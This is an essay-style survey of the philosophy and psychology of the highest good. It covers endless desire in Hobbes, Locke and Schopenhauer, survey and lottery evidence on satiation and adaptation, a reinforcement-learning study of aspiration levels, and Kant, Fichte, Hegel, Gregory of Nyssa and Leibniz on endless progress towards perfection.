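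This advice works only if the activity is worth doing apart from its results. A surgeon may love operating, but she does it to make patients well, so it would be strange for her to regret that they no longer need surgery. If a highest good left no patients to treat and no problems to solve, some valuable activities would lose their point, and the agent would need others that do not depend on something being wrong or missing.

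### Activity without improvement

A complete activity can continue forever without getting better. A man who looks at the sea every morning sees it as soon as he looks, and his ten-thousandth morning may be no better than his first. Like Torquatus's happy Epicurean, he may be both active and in an end-state.

An activity can be complete without being the best of its kind. A short-sighted woman looking at a painting already sees it, but she sees it better with her glasses on. Aristotle says that a sense is most completely active when it is in good condition and directed at the finest of its objects. Contemplation might improve in the same way, and the tense test cannot show whether such improvements ever run out. If they did, the philosopher could go on contemplating for ever but would no longer make progress.

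## Is desire endless, and would that rule out a highest good?

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes denied that there is a greatest good, because he thought people whose desires had ended could no more live than people whose senses had stopped. His view would rule out a living philosopher who is content to contemplate forever without getting better at it. John Locke and Arthur Schopenhauer later argued from their own accounts of desire that the search for a highest good was misguided.

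Each of them claimed both that people always go on wanting things and that there is no highest good. The first claim, which is about psychology, can be true even if the second, which is about value, is false. A child may want another biscuit after every biscuit, but some number may still be best for her.

### Hobbes on felicity

In chapter 6 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines happiness, which he calls "felicity", as continual success in obtaining the things that a person from time to time desires. *Hobbes On Scientific Happiness* quotes this definition along with his reason for it, that life "is but Motion" and can never be without desire or fear. He meant this literally, because he thought that minds, like everything else, consist of matter in motion, so a mind completely at rest would be dead. He thought a desire was the small beginning of a movement towards something.

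In chapter 11 Hobbes adds that people want to secure their future satisfaction as well as their present one. For example, a farmer with a full barn still has to think about next year's harvest and about thieves, so he buys another field and a better lock. Hobbes says all human beings have a restless desire for "power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He attributes this only partly to greed, because even people who would be content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping it unless they acquire more. Kings, who have the most power, protect it with laws at home and wars abroad, and then start to want fame, pleasure or admiration.

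The farmer's insecurity depends on his circumstances. If he could be certain of his food and safety, he would have less reason to want more, and Hobbes recommended strong government partly because it makes people more secure. The argument from motion applies in all circumstances, but it shows only that living people always desire something. A woman looking at the sea may want nothing except to go on looking at it. She still has a desire, as Hobbes says every living person must, but she also has what she wants. To rule out her case, Hobbes needs the further claim that desire always moves on to a *different* object.

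Hobbes connects desire with value most directly in chapter 11 of *De Homine* (1658). He argues that people who had reached a final end would have nothing left to desire. Nothing would then be good for them, because Hobbes calls things good when people desire them. They would not feel anything either, because he thought that all sensation involves some appetite or aversion. This argument assumes that desiring something means lacking it. If people can desire what they already have, they might reach a final end, lack nothing, and still have many desires.

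Hobbes also limited his claim to "the felicity of this life". He wrote that people will know the joys God has prepared for the devout only when they enjoy them. So he did not strictly contradict Aquinas, who thought perfect happiness comes after death, although he called the scholastic phrase "beatifical vision" unintelligible.

### Felicity as a highest good

*De Homine* adds that the greatest good is to progress towards ever further ends with as little hindrance as possible. Hobbes therefore seems to deny that there is a greatest good and then name one.

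The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh offered a way to reconcile these statements at a seminar that the Political Theory Research Group (2016) described. In his view, Hobbes rejected a final resting place but kept a supreme good, felicity, which is the only thing good unconditionally. People's actions are valuable because they contribute to it. A person has felicity if pleasure continually outweighs pain, and most of this pleasure comes from looking forward to things. A gardener who has grown good tomatoes for years enjoys planning next summer's crop because she knows she can do it again. Eating the tomatoes adds to her felicity mainly by giving her grounds for hope about future crops.

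Abizadeh added that Hobbes did not think people always aim at felicity, or that they ought to. On his reading, people usually get felicity as a by-product of pursuing other things. Felicity would then be the highest-ranked good without being the aim of every action, although Cicero's definition of the final good included both features.

Someone at the seminar asked whether this view was consistent. If lasting pleasures of anticipation are the ones that lead to results, the results seem to matter in their own right. Abizadeh could reply that the gardener needs harvests only because repeated failure would destroy her hope. But most gardeners would say they look forward to the tomatoes because the tomatoes are worth having.

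*Hobbes On Scientific Happiness* goes further and argues that Hobbes had an objective standard of happiness. Hobbes thought curiosity sets human beings apart from other animals, and that the pleasures of the mind allow a kind of progress that bodily pleasures do not. He called people "dull" if bodily pleasure made them less curious and ambitious. On this interpretation, such people are not really happy, even if they think they are. Leo Strauss and C. B. Macpherson, among many others, thought Hobbes made happiness a matter of each individual's own desires. Their reading fits his definition better, since it mentions success but not curiosity.

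On both Abizadeh's reading and this more objective one, Hobbes has a highest good that consists in moving from one thing to the next. Endless desire doesn't rule out such a good, because a person who ran out of desires would lose it.

### Locke on uneasiness

In the first edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke held that people will whatever seems to them the greater good. By the second edition (1694), he had changed his mind. In the revised chapter on power (Book II, chapter 21), he says that "uneasiness", the discomfort of being without something, moves the will. His example is a drunkard who knows that he is ruining his health and wasting his money, and admits that he is giving up a greater good. At the usual hour he misses his drink and his companions, and he goes back to the tavern. The greater good doesn't move him because he doesn't feel uneasy without it.

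Locke thought that people are rarely free from uneasiness. Hunger, thirst and tiredness keep coming back, and people also acquire desires for honour, power and riches. But he did not rule out contentment, and wrote that someone perfectly content with his condition would will only to continue in it. His example of the drunkard, who sees the greater good but keeps drinking, also shows that a greater good can exist without moving anyone to pursue it. Locke's psychology therefore gives no reason to deny that there is a highest good.

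Locke's doubts about the highest good come from the variety of people's tastes. Ancient philosophers asked whether it was riches, bodily pleasure, virtue or contemplation, and he compares them to people arguing about whether apples, plums or nuts taste best, which depends on who is eating. If Locke is right, no single good is best for everyone, but there may still be a best good for each person, just as each person may have a favourite fruit. Locke himself described happiness, in its full extent, as the greatest pleasure we are capable of.

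He was also writing about this life. He thought that if there is a life after death, its happiness must be agreeable to everyone, and that the "manna in heaven" would suit every palate.

### Schopenhauer on final satisfaction

Schopenhauer went further than Hobbes or Locke and claimed that the idea of a highest good is contradictory. In section 57 of *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he says that all willing comes from lacking something, and so from suffering. Getting the thing ends the suffering for a while, but then either a new desire arises or the person becomes bored, so life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom.

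In section 65 he uses this account against the highest good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing is good only because it suits what some will is striving for.
2. A highest good would satisfy a will so completely that it never wanted anything again.
3. A will cannot stop wanting, any more than time can stop.
4. So a highest good is impossible.

Step 3 depends on Schopenhauer's metaphysical belief that the inner nature of everything, including stones and plants, is a will that strives without any final aim. Without this belief, it is hard to find the contradiction in the idea of a person who has everything she wants and acquires no new wants, even if no such person has ever lived. Step 2 is also open to doubt, since the woman who wants to go on looking at the sea is satisfied but still wants something.

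Schopenhauer's claim that all willing comes from suffering is plausible for hunger but less so for a pianist who sits down to play because she happens to pass a piano. He also conceded that life is happiest when wishes and their satisfaction follow each other at intervals neither too short nor too long. This closely resembles Hobbes's felicity, but Schopenhauer saw it only as the arrangement that causes the least suffering. He thought people who wanted to keep the old expression "highest good" could apply it figuratively to the will's complete denial of itself, in which a person gives up all striving.

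Hobbes and Schopenhauer agreed that satisfaction never puts an end to desire, but Hobbes concluded that happiness lies in successful striving, while Schopenhauer recommended giving up striving. They disagreed about value, so further facts about how often people want things would not have settled the matter.

### How much people say they want

Surveys can test part of the psychological claim. The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose the lottery prize they would need for it, ignoring any practical difficulty in getting the money. Their first study had about 2,000 participants from countries including the United States, France, South Africa, China and Brazil, according to The Psychologist.

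The prizes went from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. If people's wants were unlimited, we would expect them to choose the top prize. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) reported that between 8% and 39% of people did so, depending on the country. The University of Exeter reported that in 86% of the countries most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, and that in some countries as little as $1 million would do.

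The question was only about money. Someone who would be satisfied with $10 million might still want to learn without limit, and someone who chose $100 billion might have planned to give most of it away.

Matthew Hornsey, Bain and colleagues had asked about other goods in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018). Participants rated their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem from 0 (none) to 100 (maximum). In the first of two studies, 2,392 people in nine places, including Australia, Chile, India and Russia, mostly gave ideals of about 70 to 80. More people chose the maximum for health than for happiness. On average they wanted to live to 90, and the median rose only to 120 when they were offered a hypothetical magic pill for eternal youth. Their median ideal IQ was about 130, which is high but well short of genius.

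A second study in 27 countries gave similar results. Its sample was 6,239 people according to the abstract, but 5,650 according to the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, in *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. In both studies, people from cultures that the researchers called holistic, meaning ones that emphasise contradiction and change, chose lower ideals for themselves but not for society.

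These answers suggest that many people have a definite ideal. Someone who chooses 75 for happiness may think that a life with some sadness is *better*, in which case she isn't settling for less. But the surveys measured what people want now for an imagined life, while Hobbes's claim was about what they will want next. A woman of 30 who would like to live to 120 may want more years when she is 119.

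Research on rising incomes comes closer to testing Hobbes's claim. The economist Richard Easterlin used an American survey, conducted between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which of ten desirable things, including a second car and a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that wants rise as fast as incomes, and that people always want about two more things than they have. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full data from 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer on average.

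But a list of ten things can't settle the matter. People who own all ten can't report wanting anything else, so the rich would seem to have fewer unfulfilled wants even if they wanted yachts. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, accepts this limitation but points out that Easterlin's conclusion has it too. He adds that only about half of survey respondents said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. This helps his case, though someone who doesn't want a lot of money may still always want a little more. The proportion who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so this desire seems to depend partly on circumstances.

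Bain accuses economists of teaching students that wants are unlimited without believing it themselves. He quotes a journal editor who rejected the reanalysis and wrote that very few economists believe in "literal non-satiation". A more charitable explanation is that economists need only the weaker claim that people want more than there is. If each of eight billion people wanted only ten million dollars, the total would be eighty quadrillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

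### Getting used to good fortune

People may also stop enjoying what they have. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the "hedonic treadmill", on which people get used to each improvement and return to their usual level of happiness. Brickman and others reported in 1978 that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than non-winners. Later researchers proposed that everyone has a happiness "set point", fixed largely by genes and personality.

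The strong version of this theory has not held up. In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006), Ed Diener and colleagues argued that set points can change and vary between people, and that some people adapt more than others. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* (2024) notes that most of the evidence for adaptation came from studies that looked at a single kind of event and compared different people at one time. Such studies cannot show how the same person's happiness changes.

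Researchers writing for Medical Xpress (2020) followed about 14,000 Australian adults for 16 years. Marriage and other good events improved some aspects of well-being, and bad events such as serious illness had larger effects, but most changes disappeared after three or four years. The evidence on marriage is mixed. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) cites work that found lasting changes after marriage and unemployment. *Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation Among Former Singles* (2025) studied people in Britain and Germany who had moved in with a partner. Those who married were more satisfied after one year than those who did not, but not after two.

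Lottery winners provide better evidence, because chance decides who wins how much. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. They compared players within groups whose members had won prizes of different sizes. Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, which is roughly one twenty-seventh of the amount by which people usually differ from the average. This gain is small, but they found no sign that it faded with time.

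The winners gained much less in happiness than in life satisfaction. According to Stockholm University, one question asked people how happy they would say they were, and another asked how satisfied they were with their lives nowadays. Money may therefore improve people's judgement of their lives for decades without improving their mood much.

None of this shows that people who have adapted want more. Diener and colleagues also found that set points are not neutral, and *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* reports that most people are happy. Someone who has got used to a pleasant house may simply be back at her usual level of happiness, which was already good. And a lottery winner who has been more satisfied for twenty years may still want more.

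Some kinds of happiness may depend on having something left to learn. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) gave people a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Learning the probabilities helped people choose, but the sizes taught them nothing useful. People's happiness from moment to moment depended on whether they won unexpectedly, not on how the size of the reward compared with their expectations. If this holds outside the laboratory, a person who could predict everything would lose one source of pleasure, though she might have others.

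### Learners that are never content

If people do tend to be dissatisfied, it may be because dissatisfaction helps them to learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this idea with computer simulations of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. They gave their simulated learners an internal reward with three parts:

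*w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − *ρ*)

Here *r* is the reward from the task itself, *Q* is the learner's current estimate of what the action is worth, and *ρ* is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ determine how much each part counts. The second part makes a reward worth less once the learner expects it, as in habituation, and the third compares every reward with the aspiration level.

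Most of the learners had to find food on a grid of squares, with a task reward of 1 for each step spent at the food. The researchers searched for the best settings for each type of learner and then compared the total task reward. These are the averages on a grid of seven by seven squares:

| Task | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
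| Food stays put, and the learner can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Learner moves to a random square after finding food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

A corridor of four squares shows why comparison helped. The food is in the last square, the aspiration level is 0.95, and every square starts with an estimated value of 0. The comparing learner gets 0 − 0.95 = −0.95 from an empty square, so squares it has not tried look better, and it quickly reaches the food. A learner with only the task reward gets 0 from every empty square, so it has no reason to prefer new ones and wanders at random.

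Comparison also helped when the food moved. The learners discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so staying at the food forever was worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to a learner with only the task reward and 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 to the comparing learner. After the food had gone, the comparing learner soon lowered its estimate and left, while the other kept returning to the empty square.

Dubey and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that a learner's happiness at each moment is its internal reward. On this assumption, the best performers were often moderately unhappy. In one task, the learners repeatedly chose among ten options whose average rewards kept changing. The most successful learner had an aspiration level that rose at every step. It earned 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for a learner given only the task reward, but its internal reward fell steadily as it earned more.

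Dissatisfaction was not always useful. When the ten options were almost equally good, the comparing learners earned no more than the others and had lower internal rewards. On a larger grid, where finding food always sent the learner back to the start, a learner with a fixed aspiration level began to take needlessly long routes to the food. By then it assigned a very low value to the starting area, and Dubey and colleagues suggest that it was avoiding the food so that it would not be sent back there.

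A learner can also explore without being dissatisfied. In a task with ten unchanging options, a standard method that favours options it is uncertain about earned 4,876, slightly more than the best comparing learner's 4,796. The comparing learners did better after sudden changes, which the standard method was not designed to handle.

It is also doubtful that low internal rewards are like unhappiness. In a task without a last step, subtracting 0.95 from every reward lowers the value of every policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) by the same amount, 95, so their ranking stays the same. The subtraction does change how those values compare with zero, where the learner's estimates start, but nothing in the mathematics implies that a negative number is a bad feeling. Dubey and colleagues call their definition of happiness very simple and suggest that a learner might be able to raise its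 own happiness once it had performed well enough.

### From endless desire to a highest good

If restless creatures find more food, natural selection could have made people restless whether or not there is a highest good. People might then have the best life open to them and still feel that something was missing. They could also be content with much less than the best, as someone who has grown used to poverty may want little even if her life could be much better.

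The evidence matters more if a highest good must leave nothing to desire, as Aquinas held. He accepted that people who always want something more could not have such a good, at least while they live. The surveys do not prove him wrong, because people who say that $10 million would be enough for an ideal life have not yet lived on that much.

Desire and value are more closely connected if, as Hobbes and Schopenhauer thought, things are good only because someone wants them. Even then, it matters whether satisfying a *new* desire makes a life better than never having had it. Suppose a man who has everything he wants acquires a taste for olives and then eats one. If he is now better off than before he wanted one, and he can always acquire and satisfy another taste, then his life can always improve and there is no best condition for him. If he is no better off, he had already reached the best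 condition before he wanted an olive. The philosopher Christoph Fehige argues that he is no better off, because what matters is having no frustrated desires, and creating a desire in order to satisfy it gains nothing.

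## Can an agent coherently aim at a good it approaches for ever?

The man with the olive acquires a new desire each time he satisfies the last. Immanuel Kant described a different kind of endless pursuit, in which a person always aims at the same good and keeps getting nearer to it without ever fully attaining it.

### Kant's argument for endless progress

Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), divides the highest good into virtue and happiness in proportion to virtue. Virtue comes first, because it makes people worthy of happiness. But a virtuous person who is miserable still lacks part of the highest good. Kant's argument runs roughly as follows:

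1. The moral law commands us to promote the highest good, so the highest good must be possible.
2. Its first condition is a will that conforms completely to the moral law, which Kant calls holiness.
3. So holiness must be possible.
4. No rational being that belongs to the world of the senses is capable of holiness at any moment of its existence.
5. So holiness can lie only in endless progress towards it.
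6. Endless progress requires the same person to go on existing endlessly.
7. So we must assume that the soul is immortal.

Kant calls this conclusion a postulate, meaning a claim that nobody can prove but that is inseparable from a moral law we are bound to accept. He adds the existence of God as a second postulate, because nothing in nature ensures that people are as happy as they deserve to be.

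Step 4 depends on the difference between holiness and virtue. Suppose a man finds a wallet, is tempted to keep it, and hands it in because that is the right thing to do. He acts virtuously, but a holy person would not have felt tempted. Kant thought no creature could become holy, because creatures have needs, and the desires these needs produce have physical causes unconnected with morality.

He also rejected two easier positions. He thought that relaxing the moral law until ordinary decency satisfied it degraded the law, and that hoping to become completely holy one day contradicted everything people knew about themselves. Endless progress keeps the standard strict and still gives people a way to work towards it.

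### Approach and attainment

The argument seems to switch from holiness in step 3 to something else in step 5. If a person is not holy at any moment, an endless life only gives her more moments at which she is not holy. Similarly, no value of 10 − 10/*n* equals 10, so even a complete list of the values does not include 10.

Kant replied that God is not in time and sees the endless series as a whole. In a footnote he says that the goal is infinitely remote, but God regards progress towards it as equivalent to possessing it. This makes some sense, because anyone who knows the formula 10 − 10/*n* can work out that its least upper bound is 10 without calculating each term, and God might likewise see from a person's character where she is heading.

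But if God judges people by their character, a short life should do as well as an endless one, since the character guiding their progress is the same after three steps as after three million. Kant later said something close to this in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where a person with a good disposition can expect to please God "at whatever point in time his existence be cut short" (quoted in Woo 2023, *Why Kant’s Hope Took a Historical Turn in Practical Philosophy*). Immortality is therefore unnecessary if people only need to be heading towards holiness, and it is still not enough if they must actually become holy.

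Kant needs progress that eventually passes every level below holiness, and endless time doesn't guarantee that. A bad-tempered man might become slightly less irritable every year without ever becoming patient.

The simplest repair is to weaken the duty to be morally perfect. Woo points out that in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) Kant describes a duty to strive for moral perfection, but no duty to reach it in this life. A duty to strive requires only the ability to strive, which mortals have. This weaker duty is more reasonable, but it no longer requires immortality.

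Kant's argument also depends on what the afterlife is like. He thinks that people cannot be holy because they depend on the world of the senses. As Marina observes in *Making Sense of Kant's Highest Good*, they would be limited to endless progress after death only if they still depended on such a world. If death freed them from hunger and fear, step 4 would give no reason to think they could not become holy at once.

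### An endless series of ills

In "The End of All Things" (1794), Kant himself argued that endless progress could not satisfy even a person whose moral and physical condition constantly improves and who knows that his good disposition will never change. Kant reasoned that this person's present state is always an ill compared with the better one he is about to enter. The person therefore faces an infinite series of ills, even if a greater good outweighs them.

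This objection is not convincing as a general claim about progress. A girl who plays the cello well at fourteen may play better at fifteen, but that doesn't make her playing at fourteen bad. Kant's person is in a harder position, because the moral law demands holiness now and every state he passes through falls short of it. So the objection applies better to someone trying to meet a standard than to someone simply getting better at something.

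In his essay, Kant considers the alternative that time itself ends. Good people would then continue to exist without any change, and he mentions the picture of them always singing the same "Alleluia!" Marina thinks this changelessness follows from what a final end is. Completely contented people would have no reason to want any change, so the final end could not be one more event in a series of changing events. She concludes that the highest good in this sense consists of holiness and bliss (complete independence from desires and inclinations), and doesn't include ordinary happiness.

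Kant wrote that a life in which the last thought stays the same for ever would seem like annihilation to beings who can think only in time. This changeless state goes further than happiness as rest in Aquinas, who thought that the mind would still be active. It is hard to see how people in such a state would still be alive, but in Kant's other picture they are never satisfied.

According to *The idea of the end* (2021), most scholars have read Kant's essay either as disguised political criticism or as a discussion of immortality. The paper proposes instead that Kant was examining an idea about the world as a whole. If so, the essay may not reflect a considered change of mind about the afterlife.

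### From the person to the species

Woo thinks the worry about satisfaction may help explain why Kant's later moral and political works concentrate on history. Kant believed that people take pleasure in achieving their aims, and that they need some pleasure in doing their duty in order to do it. Someone who pursued an unreachable goal for ever would never have the satisfaction of reaching it. But Woo suggests that the human species, which outlives its members, may be able to keep up a project that no individual could bear to pursue without end.

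Kant had already claimed in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that human beings develop their capacity for reason fully only as a species. A single person "would have to live excessively long" to learn to use it completely, so each generation has to pass on what it has learnt. This essay came out four years before the *Critique*, so when Kant later turned to history, he was partly returning to an earlier view. Woo also acknowledges that Kant affirmed immortality again in 1796. But the *Doctrine of Virtue*, published in 1797 as part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, discusses the ends that people have a duty to adopt without mentioning the highest good, which is surprising if Kant still thought the highest good was the sum of those ends.

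Moving the goal to the species doesn't obviously solve the problem, because only individuals can be satisfied or discouraged. A mason who spends forty years on a cathedral will not see it finished. He can finish his own wall, though, and Woo quotes Kant's remark that steady work towards an important end allows people to leave life contented. But an immortal mason could also finish one wall after another and take satisfaction in each. The mason's satisfaction comes from having smaller ends he can reach, and he can have these whether the larger project belongs to him or to the species.

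Woo (2024), in *Examining a Late Development in Kant’s Conception of Our Moral Life*, suggests a Kantian way to choose between such accounts of moral life. If nobody can prove or disprove an afterlife, we should ask which account gives people the kind of contentment that keeps up their resolve. This may be a practical reason to adopt an account, but it is not evidence that it is true.

### Could anyone have such a duty?

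Kant's first step assumes that people have a duty to promote the highest good. *On the Philosophical Incoherence of a Duty to Promote the Highest Good* argues that this duty would be incoherent even if people were immortal and had unlimited power. A morally perfect person has, by definition, done everything morality requires of her. But the highest good also includes other people's perfection, everyone's happiness, and the right causal connection between virtue and happiness. A duty to bring all this about would require her to do more than everything morality requires.

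One might answer that promoting these other things is part of being perfect. A perfect nurse does all she can to help her patients recover, and if they die anyway, she hasn't failed as a nurse. A perfect person could likewise promote the highest good without guaranteeing it. The article considers a related reply, made by the Kant scholar Lewis White Beck and others, that the highest good is the sum of a person's duties. It objects that Kant denied that anyone could have a duty to pursue her own happiness or to make another person morally perfect, though both are parts of the highest good.

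This is a serious problem for Kant, but less serious for someone who thinks we can have a duty to help other people become better, as parents and teachers try to do. The nurse's example suggests that such a person can consistently accept a duty to *promote* the highest good, but not a duty to *achieve* it.

Reath (1988), in *Two Conceptions of the Highest Good in Kant*, prefers to redescribe the goal. In what he calls the theological conception, God rewards virtue with happiness in another world. In the secular one, the highest good is a social goal for human beings to achieve, and happiness need not be proportional to virtue. Reath thinks the secular conception fits the rest of Kant's ethics better. He also points out that Kant judges whether something is morally good by whether we could will the action that would produce it, not by whether we are physically able to perform that action,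 so an ideal can exceed our abilities.

### Fichte's unreachable goal

In his lectures on the vocation of the scholar, given at Jena in 1794, Johann Gottlieb Fichte said that the final end of human beings is to bring everything non-rational under the free control of reason. In his view, they would have to become God to achieve this, so their vocation is to approach it without end. He called the unreachable goal perfection and described the human vocation as *perfecting oneself*.

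Fichte thus distinguished reaching a goal from getting closer to it, two aims that Kant had treated as one. Suppose a translator wants an English version of a Russian poem that loses nothing of the original, and knows that no such version is possible. She will fail if she aims to produce it, but she can succeed repeatedly if she aims to lose less with each draft. She can still judge her drafts by how close they come to the impossible version, just as we can compare fractions by how close their squares are to 2, although no fraction's square is exactly 2. Fichte's position is coherent in the same way, provided that people can tell which of their actions bring them closer to the goal.

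Getting closer to the good also has to be worth something. A translation that keeps nine-tenths of a poem is worth reading, but a bridge that goes nine-tenths of the way across a river is useless. Moral progress seems more like the translation, since a man who lies half as often as he used to has done other people some good. An agent whose goal was more like the bridge would have no reason to approach it if she knew she could never reach it.

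Fichte describes the path as infinitely long, which can mean two things. The path may have endlessly many steps while the remaining distance shrinks, as it does when 10 − 10/*n* approaches 10, so people can get nearer to the goal for ever. Or the distance itself may be infinite, in which case people who have taken a thousand steps may be further from where they started but are no nearer to the goal. Fichte and Kant both need the first meaning, although Kant's phrase "infinitely remote" suggests the second.

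Fichte also told his students that he must be eternal, because death could not interrupt a task that no length of time could complete. This is a more dramatic form of Kant's inference, and it has the same weakness, since people often leave tasks unfinished.

### Hegel's bad infinity

G. W. F. Hegel thought that endless approach was a sign that Kant and Fichte had misunderstood the infinite. In the *Science of Logic* (first published 1812–1816), he describes people trying to reach the infinite by going beyond each finite thing in turn. Each time they pass one limit they find another finite thing with its own limit, without end. The infinite is always beyond them, and all they can say about it is that they *ought* to reach it. Hegel called this the "bad infinity" and found it tedious rather than sublime.

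One of Hegel's examples comes from arithmetic. Written as a decimal, 2/7 is 0.285714285714…, and however many digits people write down, they have not written the exact number. The fraction gives all of it at once. Hegel thought true infinity was like the fraction, or like a circle, which is complete although one can go round it for ever. Kant's God sees a person's endless progress somewhat as we see the fraction, while the person herself is in the position of someone writing out the digits.

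Hegel made a more specific objection to Kant's moral theory in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). If virtue is a struggle against inclination, someone who overcame all her inclinations would have no struggle left and so no virtue. Progress towards perfect morality would therefore bring morality closer to its end, and Hegel suspected that Kant put perfection infinitely far away to avoid admitting this.

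Kant can give a fair answer to the second objection by distinguishing virtue from holiness. A patient who gets well stops convalescing, but she doesn't lose anything she wanted to keep. The charge of tedium doesn't apply to every kind of endless progress. Counting for ever would be repetitive, but the translator may solve a problem of rhythm in one draft and a problem of tone in the next.

Hegel's charge is harder to answer if only the final result is worth having. An agent with such an aim would never get anything she valued, however long she lived. She can avoid this only by finding value in the steps or, as Hegel himself recommended, by finding that the end is in some way already present in what she is doing.

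### Gregory of Nyssa on perfection as growth

Fourteen centuries before Kant, Gregory of Nyssa asked how people could obey the command in Matthew's Gospel to be perfect, as God is perfect, if they could never reach perfection. In *The Life of Moses* (written around 390), he answered that human perfection may itself be growth in goodness.

Gregory argues that a good can be limited only by its opposite, as life is limited by death and light by darkness. God is good by nature and has no opposite in himself, so his goodness has no limit. People who pursue virtue share in that goodness, so there will always be more of it for them to want. They therefore cannot reach perfection in the sense of a final boundary. But they can keep growing, and Gregory suggests that this growth is "perhaps" the perfection proper to human nature.

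The first step of this argument is doubtful, because a short symphony is limited in length without anything bad limiting it. Gregory could rely instead on the weaker claim that there is always more in God than finite minds have taken in. Many theologians who rejected the rest of his view also accepted this claim.

Scholars call this doctrine *epektasis*, from a Greek verb that St Paul uses for straining forward. Gregory's main example is Moses, who asks to see God's glory after he has already spoken with God face to face. Gregory concludes that truly seeing God means never satisfying the desire to see him. He may have been answering Origen, a theologian of the previous century, whom readers took to say that souls once fell away from God because they had their fill of contemplating him. If the desire to see God is never satisfied, souls can't fall away for that reason.

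Elsewhere Gregory compares the soul to a vessel that gets larger as God's goodness pours into it. A vessel that holds five litres can be full, and later it may hold ten litres and be full again. This is a good reply to Kant's series of ills, because a soul of this kind always has as much as it can hold. Its present state contains less than the next one but lacks nothing it could have had already. The comparison doesn't explain why a full vessel would want to grow. Gregory thought that experiencing the good makes people want more of it, which is plausible for music and friendship but less so for food.

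Gregory also distinguished growth from mere movement. Someone climbing a slope of loose sand may take long steps but slide back each time, getting nowhere however hard he works, while someone with firm footing on rock can climb. For Gregory the rock is Christ, and people who stand more firmly in the good progress faster. Steady commitment to one good therefore doesn't conflict with endless change.

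### Leibniz on perpetual progress

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz ends *Principles of Nature and Grace Based on Reason* (1714) with a similar view of happiness. In section 18 he says that our happiness should consist in perpetual progress to new pleasures and new perfections. He thinks it never will and never should consist in complete enjoyment, because having nothing left to desire would make our minds dull. His other reason is that God is infinite, so nobody can ever know him entirely.

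The two reasons are independent. The first is a psychological claim, which Leibniz also made in an earlier note, where he said that remaining in the same state, however high, would bring him only a stupor, not pleasure. This is an early version of the hedonic treadmill idea, and the lasting satisfaction of the Swedish lottery winners counts a little against it. The second reason depends on there being an infinite God to know.

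Leibniz also argued that always wanting more need not be unpleasant. Replying to Locke on uneasiness in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, he claimed that most of our discomforts are too small to notice. He called them semi-sufferings, and thought that continually overcoming them gives us small pleasures that add up to a real pleasure. A woman reading a detective novel isn't miserable for the three hundred pages before she learns the solution. If Leibniz is right, a person can keep moving from worse states to better ones for ever without experiencing a series of ills.

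### Three curves for a world

*The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, a collection of translations, includes a letter of 5 August 1715 to Louis Bourguet in which Leibniz asks the same kind of question about the whole world. He used three figures, whose height at each point represents the world's perfection at that time:

- On the rectangle, the world is always equally perfect, though it may change in other ways. Leibniz thought that such a world probably had no beginning.
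- On the triangle, the world had a beginning and has become more perfect ever since.
- On the hyperbola, the world has become more perfect from all eternity, with no beginning.

The last case is possible because a world can always have been improving without having started infinitely low. If *t* is the time, with negative numbers for the past, the rectangle could have a constant height of 5, the triangle a height of *t* from time 0 onwards, and the hyperbola a height of (*t* + √(*t*² + 4))/2, which always increases but stays above 0.

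| Time *t* | Rectangle | Triangle | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 5 | no world yet | 0.01 |
| −10 | 5 | no world yet | 0.10 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.10 |
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 100.01 |

On the hyperbola, the world has some perfection, however small, at every past time, and always had less before that. It has no worst state for the same reason that 10 − 10/*n* has no highest value.

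Leibniz told Bourguet that he did not yet see how to decide between these hypotheses by reason alone. But he said that on either of the two rising curves, the whole sequence of states could still be the most perfect of all possible sequences, because God always chooses the best, even though the world would not be absolutely perfect at any instant. The highest good would then be the whole sequence rather than any single state in it, since its value would depend on all the states together.

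This requires a best path. If every triangle could be replaced by one that rises twice as steeply, the world could always be made better at every moment after the first, and no path would be best. Leibniz therefore has to assume that something limits how fast a world can improve.

The curves also don't show how any particular person fares. In a world that is always equally perfect, one woman might make progress all her life while things get worse somewhere else. So the rectangle is compatible with Leibniz's account of happiness for some people, though perhaps not for everyone at once.

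### Hartshorne's self-surpassing God

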